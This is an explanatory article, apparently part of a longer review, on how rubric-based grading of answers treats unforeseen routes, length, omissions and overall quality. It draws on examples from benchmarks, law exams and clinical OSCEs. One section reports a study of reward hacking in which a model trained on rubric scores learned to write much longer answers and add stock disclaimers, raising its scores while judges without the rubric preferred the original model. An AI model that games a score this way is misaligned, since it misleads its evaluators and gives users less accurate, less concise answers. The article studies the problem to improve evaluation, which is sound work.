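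Answer C has the same problem. If the evaluator marked the three cleaning criteria as not applicable, Answer C would score 7/7, or 1.00, and so would a reply that said only "replace the silicone and run the fan". Nagl's solution is to weight the paths for equal performance, even if one has fewer steps. An alternative set of criteria could carry the same 18 points as cleaning, such as eight for removing all the old silicone, six for letting the gap dry and four for checking for leaks. Answer C would then earn all 25 points, while the short reply would earn only seven.

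German law also prohibits examiners from penalising a mistake again in steps that follow from it. This rule would protect Answer C even if the evaluator thought it was wrong to skip the cleaner. The answer could lose the eight points for that decision, but not another ten for omitting gloves and waiting time, which its method doesn't require.

Separate paths work only for routes that someone thought of in advance. For other answers, Nagl suggests either sending them to a human examiner or reserving up to a tenth of the points for sound but unforeseen solutions, with a written reason required for awarding them. The reserve can reward an extra insight, but it is too small to make up for the points lost by an answer that takes another route. With a tenth of the score set aside, Answer C could rise only from 0.28 to 0.35. Sending answers to examiners is more effective but can be expensive. In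 one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to mark about 70% of the items to keep the results as accurate as human marking.

### Recording what the list missed

NeuCLIR, a TREC track on searching foreign-language news, let assessors record important points that weren't on their lists (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*). An assessor first wrote a sample report and used it to decide which questions the systems' reports had to answer. When grading those reports, the assessor could label a sentence as containing another crucial nugget, meaning that the list should have had a question about it.

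| Language of the sources | Questions on the list | Unlisted crucial nuggets per report |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 13.71 | 1.57 |
| Persian | 13.80 | 1.89 |
| Russian | 13.76 | 0.55 |

The last column includes only sentences that the cited documents supported, so it excludes crucial points with poor citations. The assessors were also judging gaps in their own lists, so they may have been reluctant to call a point crucial after leaving it out.

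Even one or two unlisted points can matter, because the best systems answered fewer than half of the listed questions. If a report from Chinese sources answers six of them and contains 1.57 unlisted crucial nuggets, about a fifth of its important material gets no credit. NeuCLIR doesn't penalise such material, but its recall score counts only the questions on the list.

The label therefore measures the problem without correcting it, unless the evaluator adds the new questions and regrades every report.

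### Lists that change as answers arrive

Some training methods add criteria automatically. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing pairs of answers. These often concerned evidence, practicality and reproducibility, and one required the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". Such criteria may help an original, well-supported answer. But most describe general qualities, so an unexpected fact would still get no specific credit.

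Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, revise the list for each question throughout the training of a model that writes research reports:

1. Software searches the web for the question, and a language model writes an initial list from the results. These criteria stay throughout training.
2. The model in training writes several answers. The language model reads them and adds criteria for useful new information and for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word.
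3. The software discards any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the others by how much the scores vary and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Training without the added criteria lowered the model's average benchmark score by up to two points, and the gap grew as training went on. This is evidence that new answers contain information worth adding to the criteria. However, the benchmarks use fixed lists that people wrote or checked, so the higher scores don't establish that changing lists are fairer to original answers.

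The last step may even work against originality. If four of eight answers make a yes-or-no point, the scores for that point have a standard deviation of 0.50. If only one answer makes it, the standard deviation is 0.33. The software will therefore drop the unusual point first when there are too many criteria to keep. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also favours common features. Its prompt tells the model not to write criteria about very specific mistakes found in only one or two answers, unless they reflect a broader problem. This keeps the list short, but a model following it might ignore a dangerous mistake that only one answer makes, such as recommending mixing bleach with vinegar.

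Evaluators who need a stable list can look for these gaps before they start grading. One check Nagl recommends is to give the judge a version of an answer that takes a defensible alternative route and confirm that it keeps its credit. Someone other than the list's author should supply the alternative. If the evaluator asked a tiler for the best way to deal with the mould without using a cleaner, the tiler might well write Answer C, and the evaluator would see from its score of 0.28 that the list needs another path.

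## Coverage against concision

Answer C lost most of its points because it committed to one way of dealing with the mould. An answer that described both ways, along with every other tip its author could think of, could have met every positive criterion. Anyone who wants a high score but can't see the criteria therefore has a good reason to write more.

### Why an extra sentence tends to pay

On average, an extra sentence changes an answer's score by:

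(chance of meeting a new criterion × its points − chance of triggering a penalty × its points) ÷ total positive points

Most rubrics offer far more points to gain than to lose, so the result is usually positive. Suppose Answer D repeats Answer A and adds 30 tips, which bring it to 4,000 characters, or about 650 words. One tip, to run the fan after every shower, meets the criterion on preventing new mould and raises the score from 0.88 to 1.00. Another recommends steaming the mould off with a long hot shower, which makes the room damper and helps the mould grow. The answer loses no points for this bad advice, because the only penalty on the list is for mixing cleaners. The other 28 tips are harmless but unnecessary, and they don't lower the score either.

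Extra length stops helping once an answer meets every criterion. Length should therefore matter most when the list of criteria is long and answers miss many of them, as in benchmarks for research reports.

### Length and scores in practice

ResearchRubrics has about 26 criteria per question. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 between a report's length and its score for Google's and OpenAI's research systems, and a weaker one for Perplexity's. Length therefore accounts for about 4% to 8% of the variation in scores for Google's and OpenAI's systems.

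| System | Average length (words) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 7,519 | 0.677 |
| OpenAI | 6,270 | 0.664 |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 0.566 |

Perplexity's reports earned 84% of Google's score with 24% of the words, so most of the extra text in Google's reports earned little.

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the correlation. Longer reports may contain more of the required points, or judges may be biased towards length even when they check one criterion at a time. They favour the first, but say that separating the two would take an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same. The correlation could also arise if questions that call for long reports happen to have easier criteria.

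*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) ruled out that last possibility by comparing answers to the same question. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each used three levels of reasoning effort to answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge.

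Between the two models, however, longer answers did not go with clearly higher scores. Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's, at roughly 520 characters against 230, but the average scores were almost the same, 0.875 for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. At high effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055, with answers averaging 234 characters to Sonnet's 538.

Both patterns can occur together. In an invented example, two writers each produce three answers to a question with five required points. The terse writer uses 40 characters per point and the wordy one uses 92.

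| Points made | Score | Terse writer's length | Wordy writer's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 80 | 184 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 120 | 276 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 200 | 460 |

Across the six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72, because each writer needs more characters to make more points. Yet both writers average 0.67, even though one uses 2.3 times as many characters as the other. Greater length therefore goes with a higher score only when the writer uses it to make more points, rather than to make the same points in a wordier style.

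Lin concludes that judges with a rubric reward an answer for the criteria it covers, not for its length. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. If Sonnet's answers were weaker in content and the judges favoured length, the two effects could have cancelled out. No human marked the answers. Most of the questions also had an official answer, so there was less room to gain points by adding material than there would be with a question about how to plan a business.

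In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the experiment that Sharma and colleagues wanted. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 406 clinical cases in Chinese and asked for concise, ordinary or detailed interpretations. DeepSeek's median length rose from about 500 characters with the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one, and Qwen's rose from about 820 to 2,520. Scores rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters, even though the benchmark gives no points to an answer with a safety-critical error.

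The result shows that a developer can raise a model's score just by asking for more detail. An extra 1,400 characters would add about 0.08 to the score, whereas the second and third models on the benchmark's standardised cases were only 0.005 apart. The request for detail probably changed the answers' content as well as their length, so the result doesn't show that judges prefer long answers for their own sake.

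### How much experts write

The clinicians' answers in WHBench, the women's health benchmark, averaged 94 words, while Maurya and colleagues put typical model answers at 200 to 500.

Part of the difference comes from the instructions. The prompt required the models to include figures, drug names, doses and guidelines, to state how certain they were and to flag anything urgent. It also barred them from asking clarifying questions, so they had to cover every kind of patient the question might apply to, whereas a clinician may be able to rule out several by asking one question.

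The grading also favoured fuller answers. The judge treated each of the 23 criteria as failed unless the answer clearly and explicitly met it. A 94-word answer has about four words for each criterion, although some criteria only require it to avoid a mistake. Clinicians often omit points that they expect the reader to understand or that they think don't matter in the case at hand, and a judge with these instructions would count many such omissions as failures. This may partly explain why physicians met only 34% of the criteria in ClinConsensus.

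### What happens when a model trains on the list

A model trained on rubric scores is graded thousands of times, so it can learn to write longer answers because they score higher. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from this kind of training. Reward hacking means raising a score without making the improvement that the score is supposed to measure.

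They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions, using lists from RubricHub. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a judge scored them against the lists, which the model was not given, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then served as a reference panel.

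The weak judge caused the first problem. In the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's newly credited points near the start of training and 65% near the end. The weak judge had credited half-met criteria, points that answers only implied, and statements on roughly the right subject. With the strong judge, the share of rejected points stayed between 15% and 21%.

The second problem came from the lists themselves, and better matching didn't solve it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the one trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it graded without them.

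The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The panel rated the answers higher for completeness without seeing the lists, so training seems to have made them more complete in a sense that doesn't depend on one rubric. It also seems to have made them worse in most other ways.

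Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because of what the lists reward. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

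The largest gain was on criteria that call for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. These criteria carried only 8.4% of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the total improvement. A model can add the same disclaimer to every answer without learning anything about medicine.

Another result from Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that much of the problem was guessing what the list contained. The original model's medical answers scored 0.25 without the criteria in its prompt and 0.75 with them, so it could already produce most of the required content when told what to include. Without the list, a model can make more guesses by writing a longer answer.

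### False additions

Answers that make more claims also have more chances to be wrong. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, with a correlation of 0.20. They also contained more claims overall, and the proportion that were false hardly changed. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and one with 50 contains five. The rubric may give credit for the extra true claims without deducting points for the extra false ones.

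This affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. The panel's instructions tied the rating to the number of errors, with the lowest mark for five or more false claims. A longer answer could therefore lose marks even if its error rate per sentence were no higher. Counting errors is still right if the reader might act on any of them.

### How strong the evidence is

The grading without rubrics was less neutral than it sounds. The panel had to rate concision and relevance before giving an overall mark. It was also told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible, but it means the 78.4% partly reflects a preference the researchers wrote into the prompt. People with the same medical questions might have preferred the longer answers.

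All the graders were models. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel applied individual criteria, but nobody checked its overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of presence-based criteria is correlational, and that they had the resources for only one training run per setting. They didn't train a second model with more penalties, which would have tested their explanation directly.

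The other results show the same effect, but its size varies. In the science run with the strong judge, the overall rating fell by only 0.31, although graders without the rubric still preferred the original model more often. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the original's, its overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller there because HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults (22.5% against 8.6%). But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics, so they can't have improved its answers. A more likely cause is the difference in the kinds of question.

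The HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 during this training, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen a clear improvement.

### When rubric training shortens answers

Training on a rubric doesn't always have this effect. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) reduced HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data to 29 general ones. For each question, software selects the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average, and a judge's verdicts on those criteria become the reward. The researchers measured answer length in tokens, the words and parts of words that models process.

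| Reward used in training | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| A few fixed, general qualities | 601 |
| HealthBench physicians' own criteria | 425 |
| Health-SCORE's general criteria | 364 |

Under one of the 29 criteria, an answer should not be long, redundant or full of unnecessary detail, and under another, it should not contain invented clinical information. These two criteria probably helped shorten answers, but they can't be the whole explanation, because training on the physicians' own lists also shortened answers by more than a third.

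The tasks may matter just as much. In many of them, the model has to work with information it has been given, so additions are often mistakes. In one example, the user wanted a few facts about a child's ear infection rearranged into a standard clinical note. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, and scored −0.25. The trained model wrote a much shorter note that kept to the given facts, and scored 0.82. A model answering an open question about an illness could add many more true things.

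The training methods also differed. Health-SCORE's model had the criteria in its prompt during training, including the one against verbosity, so it had less to infer. Yang and colleagues caution that a shorter answer can still exploit a rubric, for instance through stock phrases and needless disclaimers. Their result shows that longer answers are avoidable, but not that readers found the shorter ones better.

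### Deducting points for length

Evaluators can also correct the score after grading. OpenAI does this in its benchmark for clinicians' tasks. *HealthBench Professional* describes the tasks, which include consultations about a patient's care, writing documents and medical research. Published summaries of the scoring method give a deduction of 1.47 points, on a scale of 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

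adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer of 4,500 characters with a raw score of 60 is 2,500 characters over. It loses 1.47 × 5, or 7.35 points, and ends up with 52.65. A 2,000-character answer with a raw score of 55 loses nothing and ranks higher.

The rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters appears to describe how scores change with length rather than what readers want. Zhao and colleagues, who based their own adjustment partly on HealthBench Professional's, explain that it estimated the relationship between score and length by varying how much models wrote. Subtracting the usual benefit of length makes it fairer to compare a wordy model with a terse one, but it doesn't show how much readers mind the extra text.

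The deduction is also too small to discourage speculative additions. Once an answer has passed 2,000 characters, adding a 100-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.29 points. In the mould rubric, preventing new mould is worth 3 points out of 25, or 12 on a scale of 100. Adding a sentence would therefore raise the expected score if it had even a one in 40 chance of meeting that criterion.

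Applying the same rate to the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained gives a rough idea of how strong the deduction is. Training raised the weighted share of criteria met from 29.2% to 42.7%, a gain of 13.5 points. At each model's average answer length, the deduction would be about 0.3 points for the original model and 11.1 for the trained one. This would remove about four fifths of the gain, but the trained model would still score slightly higher than the original, which the panel preferred.

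### Credit for short answers

Some length adjustments also raise the scores of short answers, and OpenAI appears to use one in a version of the original HealthBench. LLMReference's *HealthBench* leaderboard lists a preview of GPT-5.6 with an average length of 1,764 characters, a raw score of 55.6 and what appears to be an adjusted score of 57.0. A rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters below 2,000 would have added only 0.7, so the original benchmark seems to use different constants. The summaries of HealthBench Professional describe only a deduction, so it is unclear whether short answers gain there too.

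Zhao and colleagues state their length rule in full, which subtracts 0.0575 from a score for every 1,000 characters above the median length and adds 0.0575 for every 1,000 below it. The median was 1,151 characters for the standardised cases and 1,730 for those built from real laboratory reports. On the standardised cases, the adjustment lowered Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro from 0.453 to 0.407 and raised Kimi-K3 from 0.442 to 0.456, so Kimi-K3 took second place from it. The ranking of the ten models on the laboratory reports didn't change.

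A rule like this can reward a blank answer. Under the formula, a blank reply to a laboratory report would score 0.0575 × 1.73, or about 0.10, while the weakest model's real answers averaged 0.18 before adjustment. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the credit only to answers that include the essential points. Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate from two models and applied it to all ten, so they present the adjusted scores as a check on the ranking rather than a replacement for the original scores.

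### Caps and penalties

Length caps and negative criteria are the main alternatives. The table compares how they affect Answer A, which is about 350 characters long, and Answer D, which has 30 extra tips. All scores are out of 100.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 88 | 100 |
| Deduction above 2,000 characters | 88 | 94.1 |
| Deduction above 2,000 and equal credit below | 92.9 | 94.1 |
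| Judge reads only the first 2,000 characters | 88 | 88 or 100 |
| Three-point penalty for needless length | 88 | 88 |
| Four-point penalty for harmful advice | 88 | 84 |

A cap, such as the 400-word limit in TREC's RAG track, restricts how many points an answer can make. The writer of Answer D would have to decide whether to include the tip about the fan in the first 2,000 characters. But a cap doesn't penalize padding in answers that stay below it, and one limit rarely suits every question. Voorhees's allowance of 100 characters per nugget avoided the second problem because it grew with the number of points an answer made.

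A penalty for needless length adapts to the question better than a character count does, because the judge can consider how much the question requires. It also depends more on the judge, since one may object at 300 words and another only at 600, whereas a computer can count characters without error. ResearchRubrics penalizes verbosity and irrelevant material in this way, but its longer reports still tended to score higher.

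The penalty for harmful advice is the only rule in the table that puts Answer A ahead, and the only one that addresses what is wrong with Answer D. A writer who thought of steam in advance could name it in a criterion, but nobody can list every false thing an answer might say. The alternative is a general criterion against harmful or false statements, but then the judge has to check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than looking for a few expected ones. Criteria that required such checking carried only 3.6% of the weight in the lists Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

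Under a yes-or-no criterion, an answer also loses the same number of points whether it contains one false statement or ten. An evaluator who wants the penalty to grow with the number of false statements must have the judge count them and deduct points for each.

### Who pays for an omission and who pays for length

The person who asked the question, not the evaluator who wrote the list of key points, has to read the answer and deal with the consequences of anything it omits. Whether including a point justifies the extra reading depends on the point and the reader.

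At 240 words a minute, one of Google's reports in ResearchRubrics takes about 31 minutes to read and one of Perplexity's takes about eight. The extra 23 minutes come with a score 0.11 higher. That may be worthwhile for someone about to invest their savings, but probably not for someone idly curious. In an emergency, even a minute of reading can do harm if the instruction to call an ambulance comes at the end.

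An omission does little harm if the person can notice it and ask again. Someone who has cleaned the shower can easily ask the chatbot next how to stop the mould coming back, but someone about to add vinegar to bleach won't think to ask whether the mixture is safe. A short answer should therefore favour a warning about a danger the asker is unlikely to know of over advice they could request later.

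The number of readers matters too. A 20-word sentence takes about five seconds to read, so 1,000 readers spend 83 minutes on it in total. That time is well spent if the sentence keeps one of them out of hospital, but wasted if it tells them that cleaners come in several scents. A fixed deduction per character penalizes both sentences alike, so it can't replace a judgment about which points the reader needs.

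Evaluators can make the trade-off visible by reporting length next to coverage and by asking each model for answers of several lengths, as Zhao and colleagues did. They could also grade the first 100 words of each answer separately. A model that puts the essential points first would score well on this measure even if it went on to write a page, because a hurried reader could stop early. Answers A and D might get the same score for their first 100 words, and the difference between 88 and 100 would then be the coverage added by the other 550 words of Answer D.

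## Point totals and overall quality: essay grading, clinical examinations and model answers

On the mould rubric, the four-sentence Answer A scored 88 and Answer D, with its 30 extra tips, scored 100. A builder might still recommend Answer A, because it is quick to follow and doesn't advise steaming a damp bathroom. The graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' training study similarly reversed their preference when they worked without the rubric. Teachers and medical examiners have long known that a points total can differ from an expert's overall judgment, and they have tested which is the better guide.

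### Essays marked without criteria

In 1961 Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton published *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study of how educated readers mark essays when nobody tells them what to look for. The 53 readers included teachers of English and other subjects, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They sorted 300 essays by first-year college students into nine piles according to merit.

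The readers hardly agreed. Between them, they put about a third of the essays in all nine piles and 94% in at least seven. The typical correlation between two readers' grades was only 0.31.

Much of the disagreement had a pattern. The researchers used factor analysis to identify readers who tended to rate the same essays highly, and studied the readers' comments on the essays. They found five groups. One mainly rewarded ideas, and the others rewarded organisation, correct grammar and spelling, choice of words, or a personal style that the researchers called flavour.

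Diederich later turned these qualities into a rating scale for teachers, in which ideas and organisation counted double. A scale like this makes markers look at the same things, but someone still has to decide that ideas matter twice as much as spelling. The 53 readers had not agreed on that.

### What rubrics did for reliability and validity

In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if the rubrics score qualities separately, are specific to the task and come with sample answers or training for markers. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes the judgments valid. Validity depends on whether the criteria represent the skill the test is supposed to measure.

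Nagl reports on a mock examination in German public law in which grading was more reliable with a points scheme. The spread between markers' grades was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it.

Some of this gain may come from narrowing what markers assess. If the scheme leaves out how persuasively a student argues, markers have one less thing to disagree about, but the grade no longer reflects persuasiveness.

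### Sadler's argument

The education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued in 2009, in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading*, that no list written in advance can hold everything a competent marker sees. The argument has three parts:

- Markers sometimes find that the total contradicts their view of the whole. An essay can be outstanding without being outstanding on any single criterion, and a dull one can do well on them all.
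- Some qualities matter only in a particular piece of work, and the marker discovers them by reading it. Adding every possible quality to the list would make it unusable, and the list would still be incomplete.
- Criteria overlap and affect each other. A gap in the evidence may be harmless in one argument and fatal in another, so a fixed rule for adding up separate verdicts will sometimes give the wrong result.

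Sadler therefore wanted markers to judge the whole work first and then explain the judgment using whichever criteria turned out to matter. Answer D illustrates the second part of the argument, because no criterion covered its advice about steam but a competent reader would object to it at once.

A marker who responds to something outside the list of key points may be responding to the wrong thing. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with an essay's length, legible handwriting and use of legal jargon, and others in which markers were drawn towards a grade they had already seen. In a 1968 study of 17 US law professors who marked without a scoring guide, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58. When 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 German law scripts with a model solution but no points scheme, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47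 points on an 18-point scale. A student who got the lowest grade could not have known whether the marker had noticed a subtle weakness or just disliked the style.

Criteria make a marker's overall judgment open to challenge, even when they are incomplete. German law treats a points scheme as an aid from which the examiner may depart, but the examiner must give the essential reasons for the grade. This allows for Sadler's point that the list of criteria will sometimes be wrong, while requiring the marker to explain why. The approach works less well for language model benchmarks, where software usually adds up the points and nobody is responsible for checking whether the total makes sense.

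### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have the closest precedent for completeness scoring. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move between timed stations. At many stations, the candidate interviews or examines a standardised patient while an examiner ticks off a checklist of things the candidate should ask, do or say. The examiner may also give a global rating, an overall judgment of the performance, for instance on a five-point scale from fail to excellent.

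Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in an examination of technical skill. In 1996, 53 surgery residents with one to six years of postgraduate training performed operations on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist for the task and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating.

The researchers measured how consistently residents did across the eight stations with Cronbach's alpha, a reliability statistic on which 1 is perfect.

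| Score | Consistency across stations |
|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.79 |
| Global rating by the surgeon who had filled in the checklist | 0.89 |
| Global rating by the other surgeon | 0.85 |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, an examination scored with these checklists would need about 17 stations instead of eight to reach 0.89.

The global ratings also carried information that the checklists lacked. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Level of training is an imperfect sign of skill, but the results were very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent assessments of the operations' outcomes.

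Filling in a checklist first did not make the global rating more reliable or more valid. The surgeons apparently didn't need a list to notice what mattered. But they were experts judging how well someone operated, which differs from deciding whether a written answer contains the right information.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues asked 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors to interview two standardised patients with psychiatric problems for 15 minutes each. An examiner scored each interview on a yes-or-no content checklist and gave it a global rating. The family doctors got the highest global ratings but scored significantly lower on the checklists than either the residents or the students.

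A likely explanation is that experienced doctors skip questions whose answers wouldn't change what they do. A student who suspects depression may work through every symptom in the textbook, while a doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients may ask four well-chosen questions and spend the rest of the time on how the patient is coping. Each skipped question counts as an omission on the checklist, even if the doctor had good reason to skip it.

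However, the family doctors' diagnoses in the Hodges study were not significantly more accurate than the other groups'. The study is therefore good evidence that checklists can penalise an experienced doctor's style of interviewing, but weaker evidence that the style produces better results.

### Later findings on checklists

Hodges and colleagues used only two stations, both in psychiatry, and Wood and Pugh (2019) tested whether the result held more widely. They analysed three sittings of a nine-station OSCE for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one of the 27 stations showed a rise in global ratings with training but no rise in checklist scores. In 13, both rose equally.

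This is strong evidence that checklists can detect progress during training. But all the candidates were residents, so it doesn't show what happens to scores after training. A resident could score higher by becoming more thorough, then score lower ten years later after learning what to leave out.

Other results vary with the examination. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three ways of scoring 144 residents. Checklist scores correlated at only 0.19 with a global rating and 0.13 with a nine-item competence scale, while the rating and the scale correlated at 0.85 with each other. The checklist was also unreliable, which limits how strongly its scores could have correlated with any other measure.

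*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound. The checklist and the global rating both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items had five levels instead of the usual yes or no, which may explain why it did well, since it could record how well a physician did something as well as whether they did it.

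Some instruments also rely on expert judgment of a few broad qualities. Jiang and colleagues describe one called IDEA, which examiners use to rate the clinical reasoning in written notes, including how the writer summarises the case and explains the diagnosis. Its scores had a reliability of 0.53 to 0.64, and a revised version reached 0.84. Judgments of reasoning quality can therefore be fairly reliable without a list of required facts, provided the instrument specifies what to judge.

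### Scoring only the decisions that matter

Examiners could also keep checklists but change the items on them. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, distinguish lists that reward doing everything from lists of items that help tell competing diagnoses apart. For a patient with chest pain, a thorough list might include questions about appetite, sleep and childhood illnesses. A discriminating list would include whether the pain gets worse when the patient lies flat, because that suggests inflammation around the heart rather than a heart attack. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that in earlier research on physical examinations, scores from discriminating lists generalised better than scores from thorough ones.

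Georges Bordage and Gordon Page developed key-feature problems in the 1980s for the Medical Council of Canada's licensing examination, to replace long simulated cases that rewarded candidates for gathering information even if it wasn't useful. A key feature is a critical step in resolving a particular case, especially one where candidates are likely to go wrong. Candidates read a short case description and answer a few questions about only those steps.

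Suppose a 60-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain and a weaker pulse in one arm than in the other. These signs suggest a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The key features might be to suspect a tear, to order an urgent scan and to avoid the clot-dissolving drugs that doctors sometimes give for a heart attack. Candidates get no points for correctly recording the man's allergies and family history, because most would do so and it doesn't resolve the case.

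Questions of this type usually limit how many options a candidate may choose, and a candidate who exceeds the limit can lose all credit for the question. This removes the incentive to list everything. If the question had asked for the two most important things to do next, Answer D could not have earned points with a lucky guess about the bathroom fan.

Because each case tests only two or three decisions, an examination needs many cases to give a reliable result. The score also doesn't measure routine steps, which can matter a good deal to a real patient. Someone also has to decide which steps are critical. Doctors often disagree about what belongs on a clinical checklist, as *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* points out, and a shorter list makes each choice matter more.

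*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) defends a compromise. It argues that much criticism of checklists concerns long lists of yes-or-no items, which many examiners no longer use. The final-year medical examination at the University of Leeds typically has 13 items per station, with different weights. Some items are key features, and others combine several small steps into one item with three levels (such as inadequate, adequate and excellent).

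Homer and colleagues rescored one sitting of 250 to 270 candidates with a simpler scheme, in which each item was worth no more than one point. The result changed for only eight candidates, or 3%. But these candidates were near the pass mark, and if one candidate in ten counts as borderline, the change affected about 30% of the borderline group. An examiner deciding whether a particular student is ready to practise could not ignore a difference of this size, though a developer ranking models reasonably could.

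They also report that the original scores matched examiners' global ratings better than the simpler scores did. This supports using professional judgment to set the weights, with two reservations. The simpler scheme gave no credit for an adequate performance on some three-level items, so the schemes differed in more than their weights. The global ratings also came from the same examination, so the closer match shows that the weights reflected what examiners considered important, but not that the examiners were right.

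### Comparing two answers

An evaluator can also ask which of two answers is better, without giving either a score. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one thing an absolute value. In comparative judgment, several people make many such choices, and a statistical model turns them into a ranking. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength and assumes that:

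chance that A beats B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the two strengths, and e is about 2.718. If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.7, people should choose A about 67% of the time. The computer finds the strengths that best fit people's choices.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested comparison against rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as preparing a reply brief or summarising a credit agreement. The tasks and their rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company. Lawyers had written 2 to 26 criteria for each task, including penalties for invented or irrelevant material.

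The study worked as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three intended levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt asked for that level on six qualities, which were depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity.
2. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level, so that the result would not depend on one lucky or unlucky draft.
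3. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level, without knowing which was which. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs.
4. The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, and they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

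| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the intended better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference looks much larger in the second row than in the first because the second row pools about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. An individual lawyer who compared two answers agreed with the intended order only two times out of three. But if each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Someone with only one lawyer to judge a pair of answers should expect results closer to those in the first row.

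The time saved also depends on the design. Three answers make three pairs, so both methods required three judgments per task. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and comparing all of them would take longer than scoring each answer once. Evaluators can compare only some pairs and use the model to estimate the rest, but then they have less evidence for each position in the ranking.

### Whether the intended order was the right one

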